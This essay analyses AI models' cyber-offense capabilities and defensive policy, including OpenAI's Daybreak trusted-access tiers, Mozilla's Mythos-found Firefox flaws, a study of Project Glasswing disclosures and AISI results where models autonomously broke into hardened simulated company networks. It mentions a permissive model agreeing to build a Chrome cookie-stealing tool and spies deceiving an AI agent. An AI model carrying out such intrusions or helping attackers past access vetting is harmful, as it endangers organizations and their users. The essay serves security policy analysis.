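By November, the testing company Vals had compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers through Daybreak. In two simulated company networks, the Daybreak model reached about 81% of the goals and the DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED story. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the attacker had to pass from one company into another. There the Daybreak model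 reached 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make about six to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model. For attacks that are easy to repeat, the lower price may matter more than the eight-point gap in goals reached.

Closed models keep improving. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Each such improvement gives defenders a new lead over attackers who rely on models they can download.

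### When six months is too short

Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, and a company gets a new closed model on the day it comes out. If finding the flaws takes one month, writing and testing the fixes takes two, and installing them everywhere takes four, the last machine is patched after seven months, one month after attackers can download an equally good model.

Small changes to these invented figures give different results:

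| Case | Wait for access | Find | Fix | Install | Total | Against a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 months | 1 month late |
| Finding becomes almost instant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 months | Just in time |
| Finding and fixing take half as long | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 months | Half a month to spare |
| Access comes two months late | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 months | 3 months late |

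A tool that only finds flaws can save little time, because installation takes more than half of the seven months. If the lead is four months, the low end of AISI's range, installation alone takes all of it.

The example is too simple in two respects. Attackers also need time to search once they have the model, and if that takes them a month too, they find the flaw just as the last installation finishes. But a fix can reveal the flaw long before attackers have an equally good model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. In the example, a fix published at the end of month three would leave users exposed for up to four months, regardless of the gap between the best models.

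Each new model gives defenders another six-month lead on the flaws that earlier models couldn't find, but if the work keeps taking seven months, each model brings another month of exposure. For the advantage to last, defenders must either finish the work within the lead every time or find so many flaws that few are left for later models. The later sections on fixing flaws first, the delay in installing fixes and organizations that cannot use the tools discuss whether they can.

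There is some evidence of what happens when defenders lose their lead. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3, which he considered comparable, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. A wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected it.

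Two differences weaken his comparison. Epoch scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, and selected defenders had already been using Mythos for months when GLM-5.3 came out. The calm he saw may have been partly a result of that head start, which an open release in April would have eliminated.

### How trusted access works

OpenAI relies on *trusted access* to keep its most permissive models away from attackers. The program, which OpenAI expanded in April, gives verified users models that refuse fewer security requests. Individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026). Users also make legal attestations and accept limits on how they may use the model.

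OpenAI asks more of users when it gives them models that will do more. Daybreak Blue, the starting tier for most defenders, lifts the filters that OpenAI runs around its general models, but the models can still refuse requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to do security work and refuse less. From 1 September, OpenAI required every individual Daybreak user to log in with a hardware security key. Because the key is a physical device, a thief can't get in just by tricking someone into revealing a password.

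After approving users, OpenAI still monitors what they do and compares it with intelligence about known attackers. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can reduce a user's quota, require a new login, move the account to a lower tier or close it.

In May, OpenAI wrote that before widening access it would need to be more certain of users' identities, their targets and their permission to do the work. An ID photo helps only with identity. The code a user asks for may not reveal their purpose, because a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) and a criminal may need exactly the same code.

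To demonstrate what Daybreak Red allows, OpenAI published an example request that doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker. The request is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so stealing them can give an attacker the same access as stealing passwords. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, while the other three setups in OpenAI's demonstration refused. A tester could use such a program to show a client what an intruder on an employee's laptop could take, but an intruder could also use it to steal that data.

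Context can help, because a long series of requests aimed at unrelated organizations looks much more suspicious than a single request. But users can lie about context, as the spies who used Anthropic's agent did. An identity check would have hindered them, though perhaps only slightly, because a state can supply real people, real documents and a real company. Anthropic detected the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. OpenAI also can't track code once a user has copied it to a machine the company can't monitor.

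### What a stolen account would be worth

In August OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as linking several exploits, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

An attacker who steals an ordinary account gains almost nothing for this kind of work, while one who steals an account with Daybreak Red gets about 63 times as many requests completed. The model's refusals provide most of the protection for ordinary accounts but hardly any for those with Daybreak Red, which depend instead on the login, the monitoring and the honesty of the account's owner.

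The figures come from OpenAI's internal test, which measured whether the model responded to a request. The test didn't measure how many of the answers would have worked in a real attack, or how many an attacker could have obtained elsewhere. A Blue account could still be harmful in the wrong hands, since it supports searching for vulnerabilities and analyzing malware, which are also dual-use skills.

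In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron showed that outsiders could take over OpenAI accounts. Working under OpenAI's bug bounty program, they got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some users of its community forum, including employees, by combining a flaw in the forum's software with a weakness in how OpenAI's services shared logins. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI fixed its side within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500.

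This was authorized research and did not involve misuse of Daybreak, but it shows a limit of hardware keys. The researchers took over sessions where the user was already logged in, so they never had to pass the login screen that a key protects. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking for the key again before sensitive work. Its April plan lists renewed authentication among the measures it can take when risk rises.

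The Hacktron case also shows why it is worth giving security researchers permissive access. The researchers used a version of Anthropic's Claude with relaxed limits for authorized security work, and they told OpenAI what they found. Mohan Pedhapati, a team member, said in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that a similar break-in would have taken him two to three months without AI. This one took the team less than three days. The researchers also hoped the work would earn them access to one of OpenAI's less restricted security models.

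### Broad or narrow access

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect these capabilities to spread, but they disagree about who should have them first. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that the capabilities could soon reach people who were not committed to using them safely, with potentially severe consequences. It kept Mythos to a small group of partners. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* described the two companies as opposites on this point.

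OpenAI decides who gets its most permissive models. It writes the criteria, approves the applicants and can remove them. It wants to set rules that any legitimate defender can meet, rather than limit access to a short list of chosen partners. It also wants to automate the checks so that approval does not depend on someone's judgment in each case.

The best argument for broad access is that a short list of approved users can't include every defender. Hospitals, water utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software all run or write code that attackers target. They often know their own systems better than any outside partner, but they can't benefit from a head start if they aren't allowed to use the tools. OpenAI plans to reach the smallest of these defenders through security vendors and other intermediaries.

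Foreign defenders have another reason to distrust central control. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without their own frontier labs should seek guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

One argument for narrow access is that a single company's fix can protect millions of people who never use the model. If Google finds and repairs a flaw in Chrome, every user who installs the update benefits. Giving access to a few dozen makers of widely used software might therefore deliver much of the defensive gain, and a lab can get to know a few dozen organizations well.

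Each additional account adds some risk. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1% chance of theft or misuse during a six-month lead, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one failure is about 5%. With 10,000 accounts, it is more than 99.99%, and the expected number of failures is ten. An attacker who gains access this way doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

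However, one stolen account does much less damage than a public release of the weights. OpenAI can limit how much the account is used, notice unusual activity and cut it off, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. The calculation shows that broad access will probably lead to at least one stolen account, but the harm depends on how quickly OpenAI notices, and it has not published figures on that.

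In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that powerful hacking AI could no longer be kept in friendly hands. He was close to right about attacks on weakly defended networks, but too early about writing exploits. A month later, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits that the best closed models completed about half the time.

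The case for narrow access is therefore strongest for new models that can build exploits, and only until a comparable model can be downloaded. After that, keeping them from legitimate defenders gives attackers an advantage and protects nobody. Broad access makes more sense from the start for reviewing code, sorting reports and testing patches, because many more organizations need to do this work and a stolen account is less dangerous. OpenAI's tiers roughly follow this division. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers and said it would expand access over time. This is closer to Anthropic's approach in April than OpenAI's statements that month suggested.

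## Whether fixing flaws first leaves attackers with fewer to use

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. In April 2026 Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, argued in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can now do this and "finally have a chance to win, decisively". His team at Mozilla, which makes the browser, had searched its code with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and a single release, Firefox 150, included fixes for 271 of the vulnerabilities the model found.

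### The finite-flaws argument

Holley thinks attackers have had the advantage because people could find flaws that machines could not. Mozilla's automatic testing relied largely on fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks but tests some parts of the code poorly. Expert researchers find the remaining bugs by reading the source code, but they are scarce and the work is slow. An attacker can spend months on a single bug, while a defender would have to do the same work across the whole browser.

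From there he argues as follows:

1. Models such as Mythos can find every kind of flaw that an expert can.
2. This makes all discoveries cheap, which erodes the attacker's advantage.
3. The flaws in a program like Firefox are finite in number.
4. Defenders can therefore find them all.

For the first step, Holley relies on Mozilla's experience, which turned up no category or complexity of flaw that humans could find but the model couldn't. But a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models, given the vulnerable files, could rediscover real flaws that AI had found before. Across all runs, the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeated scans found more, and spreading the scans across different models found more still.

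The third step is true but weak, because a finite number of flaws can still be very large. Holley has a better argument. He doesn't expect future models to find flaws that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules they could reason about. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote to its post that if AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

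The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150 lists only 41 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities. The 271 figure counts individual defects in the code, and one CVE can cover several of them.

Firefox still had flaws to fix after seven months of searching. Firefox 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 CVEs, about half of them high severity, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). That is more than twice as many as Firefox 150 fixed. If flaws were running out, later releases should need fewer fixes. Holley may still be right in the long run, because better models arrived between the two releases and Mozilla may have bundled its bugs differently.

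The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) endorsed Mozilla's conclusion in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, writing that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. His title uses "zero-days" broadly, since neither he nor Mozilla describes an attack that used any of the 271 flaws.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

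Fixing a flaw hinders an attacker only if the attacker already knows about it or would have found it later. Researchers call the independent finding of one flaw by two parties *rediscovery*, and they have long disagreed about how common it is. If flaws are sparse, searchers keep finding the same ones, so each fix is likely to remove a flaw an attacker could have used, but if they are dense, a defender can fix hundreds and remove few that the attacker knows about.

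In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws may do little to reduce the number left for attackers. He reasoned that if searching used up a program's flaws, reports of new ones should decline as the program aged, and he found little sign of that. He gave no single rate for how often others rediscover the same flaw, but concluded that it might be too low to justify the harm that publishing flaws can do.

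Two 2017 studies estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and found that 15% to 20% had a second finder within a year. An attacker holding five flaws would lose an average of about 0.3 a year at the RAND rate and up to one a year at the *Taking Stock* rate.

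The difference probably comes from the data. Owners of a private stockpile keep the exploits that stay secret, so their collections tend to contain flaws that are hard to find, while public bug reports tend to cover flaws that someone has found, often with tools that other people also use. Neither study measured the rate when both sides search with AI.

The size of the pool matters as much as the number of fixes. Take an attacker who holds five flaws and a defender who fixes 271, chosen at random from everything in the program:

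| Flaws in the program | Attacker's flaws removed, on average | Chance that the attacker loses all five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Practically zero |

The average is 5 × 271 divided by the number of flaws. Even in the smallest pool, where the defender fixes nine flaws in ten, the attacker has a 40% chance of keeping at least one. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had, so we can't tell from the 271 fixes alone which row applies.

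Real searches aren't random either. A flaw that an attacker has kept through years of fuzzing may be harder to find than most, so 271 fixes could remove fewer of the attacker's flaws than the table shows. If both sides use similar models, the fixes may remove more.

AI appears to make it more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. The developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines, reported in August that other researchers had independently found several bugs that AI tools had already identified. The developers inferred that attackers could probably find such bugs too, and decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version (OpenSSH, 2026).

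Weaker models find some of the bugs that stronger ones find, but far from all. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are too few to estimate a rate, and a model that misses a bug in three attempts might find it with more attempts.

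When different people are more likely to find the same flaw independently, fixing it is more valuable and leaving it unfixed is more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to know about it already or to find it soon. If an organization runs an AI scan and leaves the results in a queue, attackers may find the same flaws before it fixes them.

### New flaws replace old ones

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) examines what happens when programmers keep adding flaws. In its model, the number of undiscovered flaws grows with new code, new dependencies and configuration mistakes, and shrinks as searchers find flaws and developers remove or rewrite old code. If no new flaws are added, searching eventually brings the number to zero, as Holley expects. Otherwise, the number levels off when flaws are found or removed as fast as new ones are added.

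If we ignore rewriting, the number of hidden flaws settles at the number of new flaws per year divided by the share of hidden flaws that searchers find per year. With 100 new flaws a year and a discovery rate of 10%, about 1,000 stay hidden. If AI makes searching five times as effective, that falls to 200. If AI-written code also triples the number of new flaws, it is 600. And if that code is so hard to follow that searching becomes only twice as effective, 1,500 flaws stay hidden, more than without AI.

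These numbers are invented, but they show that Holley's argument depends less on flaws being finite than on the discovery rate rising faster than the rate at which new flaws are added. They also show why Mozilla was right to worry about whether people can understand the code, since that affects both rates.

### What Glasswing firms did with early access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tested the argument by using Anthropic's early-access program, Project Glasswing, as an experiment. He studied its 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, as well as IBM, which joined in May. He combined 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026 with records of who found each flaw and whether attackers used it.

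Anthropic didn't choose these firms at random, so he compares them with firms that had no access. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. He measures how much faster the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' from the six months before the launch to the six months after. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from other countries, but it stops in May because some of them may have joined the program when Anthropic expanded it in June.

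Disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month on a base of 29. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. Disclosures rose for memory errors, which a crash can confirm, and about as much for flaws such as missing permission checks, which a tool can recognize only if it can infer what the software is supposed to do. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so as far as Mosk can tell, the firms weren't clearing out old reports.

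The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Compared with the 26 large firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%, though that estimate covers just the first two months, before the steepest increase. The Chinese group is also an odd match for Microsoft and Apple, since two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of its flaws. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its disclosure rules after the launch and found none.

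It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month from its own security team before the launch and 32 after it. But flaws credited to outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, rose from 18 to 54 a month, a larger absolute increase. Most of these outsiders were newcomers. Public models had also improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to everyone in February, and when Mosk adds a separate effect starting that month, the increase he attributes to Mythos drops to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because launch partners already had Mythos in March.

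#### Fixing times

The flaws that became public show no sign that the additional reports overwhelmed the people who write the fixes. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. The Glasswing firms fixed the reported flaws about as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The makers of Linux distributions, who had no access to Mythos, still shipped fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day.

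*SoK* (2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, also examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time to fix a flaw was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The initiative gives vendors 120 days, so they may be working to the deadline. Chrome's developers fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, compared with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026.

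These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all the Glasswing firms, so many of the flaws the model found may still have been waiting for a fix. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes.

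#### Where the outside researchers went

Software makers often pay outside researchers to report flaws through bug bounty programs, and a vendor with Mythos competes with them to find the same flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom vendors or databases had credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch than researchers with no such background. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code and were no more likely to stop working.

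So part of the benefit may have reached firms outside the program. The effect per person is small, about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for the most exposed researchers, and some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Outside reports still rose because newcomers more than made up for the researchers who moved away.

### A smaller share, but not fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk's main result about attackers is that this share then fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. Mosk also looked at zero-days in the narrower sense of flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public.

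| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | Down 0.92 points from 1.42% | Down 0.61 points from 1.64%, not significant |
| Within three months | Down 0.78 points from 1.73%, not significant | Down 1.24 points from 1.89% |
| Already in use at publication | Down 0.85 points from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points from 1.42% |

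The comparison with Chinese firms is fragile because it includes only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers used within three months. Security firms also take much longer to notice attacks on Chinese products. The median delay after publication is 175 days, compared with zero for Glasswing firms' products. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms is better, and it shows a significant fall over three months but not over one. Because the program includes only 13 firms, Mosk calls the decline suggestive, not established.

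Even if the decline is real, it doesn't mean fewer attacks. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws a month, counting only flaws exploited within three months of publication. Total disclosures rose by two thirds or more. With the number of exploited flaws constant, a two-thirds rise in disclosures lowers the share exploited by 40%, and a doubling lowers it by half.

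Dilution of this kind could explain the whole effect. The estimated fall over three months, relative to the large non-Chinese firms, is about 66%, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from 13% to more than 100%. A fall of 40% or 50% is well within that range, so the data are consistent with no reduction in attacks. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution.

He gives a good reason why the zero-day share in particular would drop. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody catches an attack. Attackers usually aren't using the flaws that a model finds by reading code, so adding hundreds of them to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

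For Holley to be right, the *number* of zero-days has to fall. It didn't fall, but this was a weak test. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of those they used in the six months after it. The statistics for exploitation within three months are compatible with a drop of about two thirds in the number of exploited flaws, or with a rise of almost 40%. Mosk concludes in his abstract that frontier AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. His evidence supports this only in the sense that firms fixed flaws that attackers weren't using. It doesn't show that attackers would otherwise have found those flaws.

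The extra flaws looked usable. The number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. A widely used system that forecasts the chance of an attack on each CVE in the next 30 days rated them as likely to be attacked as earlier flaws. Yet the number that attackers used stayed about the same. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, defenders may have to remove a great many flaws before attackers run short.

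### Why VulnCheck's numbers point the other way

Counts for the whole software industry seem to contradict the flat number at Glasswing firms. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that are exploited at a steady rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, twice as many flaws would mean twice as many exploited flaws.

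VulnCheck's 1.4% matches Mosk's figure from before the launch only by coincidence. VulnCheck counts every flaw that it newly listed as exploited in a period, however old the flaw is, and divides by the number of CVEs published in that period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). A flaw published in 2019 that attackers first used in 2026 counts in the numerator but not the denominator, so the figure is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw.

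| Measure | What counts as exploited | Share | Change in the number exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosk | Glasswing firms' flaws used within a month of publication | 1.4% before the launch | No significant change |
| VulnCheck's ratio | Flaws of any age newly listed as exploited | 1.4% in the first half of 2026 | From 884 in all of 2025 to 1,363 by mid-November 2026 |
| VulnCheck, by year of publication | Flaws published in 2025 and used by the end of that year | 1% | 422 flaws in 2025 |

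The 2025 figures depend heavily on the definition. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its exploited list in 2025, but only 422 of them (47.7%) had 2025 identifiers. The 1% in CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* counts only those 422.

The ratio was steady only within 2026. In the first half of 2025 it was 1.9%, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). So the number of exploited flaws has grown, but more slowly than the number of CVEs. By mid-November it was 54% above the total for 2025.

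Some of this is compatible with Mosk's result. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 new CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to his figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Quick exploitation of new flaws held steady across the industry, as it did at the Glasswing firms. VulnCheck's total also includes old flaws and many products from other makers. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in that half-year were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of these were in WordPress plugins.

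The second half of the year looks worse. VulnCheck listed 495 flaws as exploited from January to June, or about 82 a month. To reach 1,363 by mid-November, it must have added another 868, or nearly 200 a month. Mosk's comparison of how many flaws were exploited covers those published up to May, so it would miss most of any surge that began in the summer. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, though, because catalogs record when somebody reported an attack.

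Google's threat researchers also saw attackers exploit more flaws, with the average rising from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, with 22 in August alone. Google attributed most of the growth to flaws that were already public, which attackers may have turned into exploits with AI. The US government's narrower list had shown no increase by July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

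The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is a poor way to settle this question, because the number of CVEs depends on bookkeeping as well as on flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have added old records to the catalog. More organizations can also issue CVE numbers now, which is one reason Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure, and it has probably gone up across the industry.

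Attackers can also exploit a flaw that a defender found first. Garrity checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws and found 14 that attackers had used. An AI system from Hacktron discovered one of the flaws on Google's list, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days.

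### What carries over to Daybreak

Mosk's results support one part of OpenAI's case, that large software makers with a strong model can publish many more flaws, including serious ones, without taking longer to fix those that become public. That probably holds for OpenAI's models too. At launch, Daybreak's GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos at writing exploits, scoring 40.7 to 57.2 on the ExploitBench results that Mosk cites. But writing exploits is a different skill from finding flaws to fix, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

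Daybreak and Glasswing differ more in their customers than in their models. When a Glasswing partner such as Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in a product, the fix can protect everyone who uses it, but a retailer that uses Daybreak to fix its own ordering system protects mainly itself. A thousand Daybreak customers could therefore do less for everyone else's security than a dozen Glasswing partners.

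On the other hand, attackers often use flaws in software that no Glasswing launch partner makes. The developers of a WordPress plugin were unlikely to be among Anthropic's launch partners, but they can apply to OpenAI. If they do, and have time to fix what Daybreak finds, it could reduce the number of flaws in the kind of software that made up a third of VulnCheck's list.

OpenAI's program also makes Mosk's comparison harder to interpret. Cloudflare, an OpenAI launch partner, is one of the 26 large firms that represent companies without Mythos, while Cisco, another OpenAI partner, is in the Glasswing group. Some firms in both groups may have been using OpenAI's models in April and May. The gap between the groups measures what Mythos added to the tools they already had, which may be less than what AI added overall.

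The two V8 flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found and the share of advanced requests it completed in OpenAI's test show what the model can do. Unlike Mosk's data, they don't measure how many flaws in customers' software attackers went on to exploit. A similar study of Daybreak would need records of which firms got which model and when, as well as comparable firms that had no access. OpenAI lets any legitimate defender apply, which makes such firms harder to find, because those that stay out may differ in budget, staff or interest in security. The study would need to track the number of exploited flaws in customers' software, because the number found can rise and the share exploited can fall while attackers use as many as before.

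## What attacks at machine speed are and how far they have come

Mosk suggested that attackers left so many new flaws unexploited because they had limited capacity. AI could add to that capacity by carrying out attacks at *machine speed*, meaning without waiting for a person at each step. The phrase is the reporter's own wording in NDTV's May article. It covers four abilities, which AI may develop at different times.

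| Ability | What gets faster | What it puts under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast discovery | Finding a flaw | The defender's own search for flaws |
| Fast exploit writing | Turning a flaw into a working exploit | Patching |
| Fast movement | Getting from a first foothold to valuable systems | Monitoring and response |
| Mass attacks | Working on many targets at once | Any defense that relies on skilled attackers being scarce |

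The WEF's point about attackers finding one way in faster concerned discovery, while the IMF's point about attackers using flaws before anyone can fix them concerned both discovery and exploit writing. The IMF worried that many banks could be affected at once because they share software, not because attackers can work on many targets.

Tyagi mostly meant mass attacks. He told NDTV that a small group can now automate reconnaissance, phishing, malware writing and the search for flaws. He also mentioned "adaptive attack execution", which may include movement inside a network, but he didn't say how quickly it happens. Merritt, the Aviatrix chief executive, was more concerned with movement inside a network, but he talked about how far an intruder gets rather than how quickly.

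An attacker can benefit from one of these abilities without the others. An agent that takes two days to cross a network gives a monitoring team plenty of time to notice it, but an attacker who can afford to run 500 copies can attack 500 companies in those two days.

### From a weak test network to a hardened one

The most detailed public tests of movement through a network use simulated company networks, called ranges. In March 2026 the UK government's cyber defense agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported on one such simulation. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model reached the end.

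The following month, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed three attempts in ten on The Last Ones, the same 32-step network range on which Kimi K3 later completed one in ten. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

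In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a company with industrial machinery. By December, AISI had built Zero Energy, a much harder network.

| Test | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
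| The Last Ones, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's improvement from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. Its success on Cooling Tower is a better sign of progress, because the earlier version never finished that range. The jump on Zero Energy is too large to be luck, though even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

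Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, administration and research. The models were told only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The models formed hypotheses about how the defenses worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

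AISI built the network with help from SpecterOps, according to Help Net Security. Atkinson, the firm's chief technology officer, emphasizes attack paths, and the result supports him because the models found a way through a network that specialists in finding such paths had helped design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

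The five hours in Engadget's headline were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Fifteen hours is not especially fast for an intruder, and a team that reviewed its alerts every hour would have about fifteen chances to notice. The cost matters more for mass attacks, since 100 attempts at the median price would cost about $16,800, and someone with enough computing power could run them all at once.

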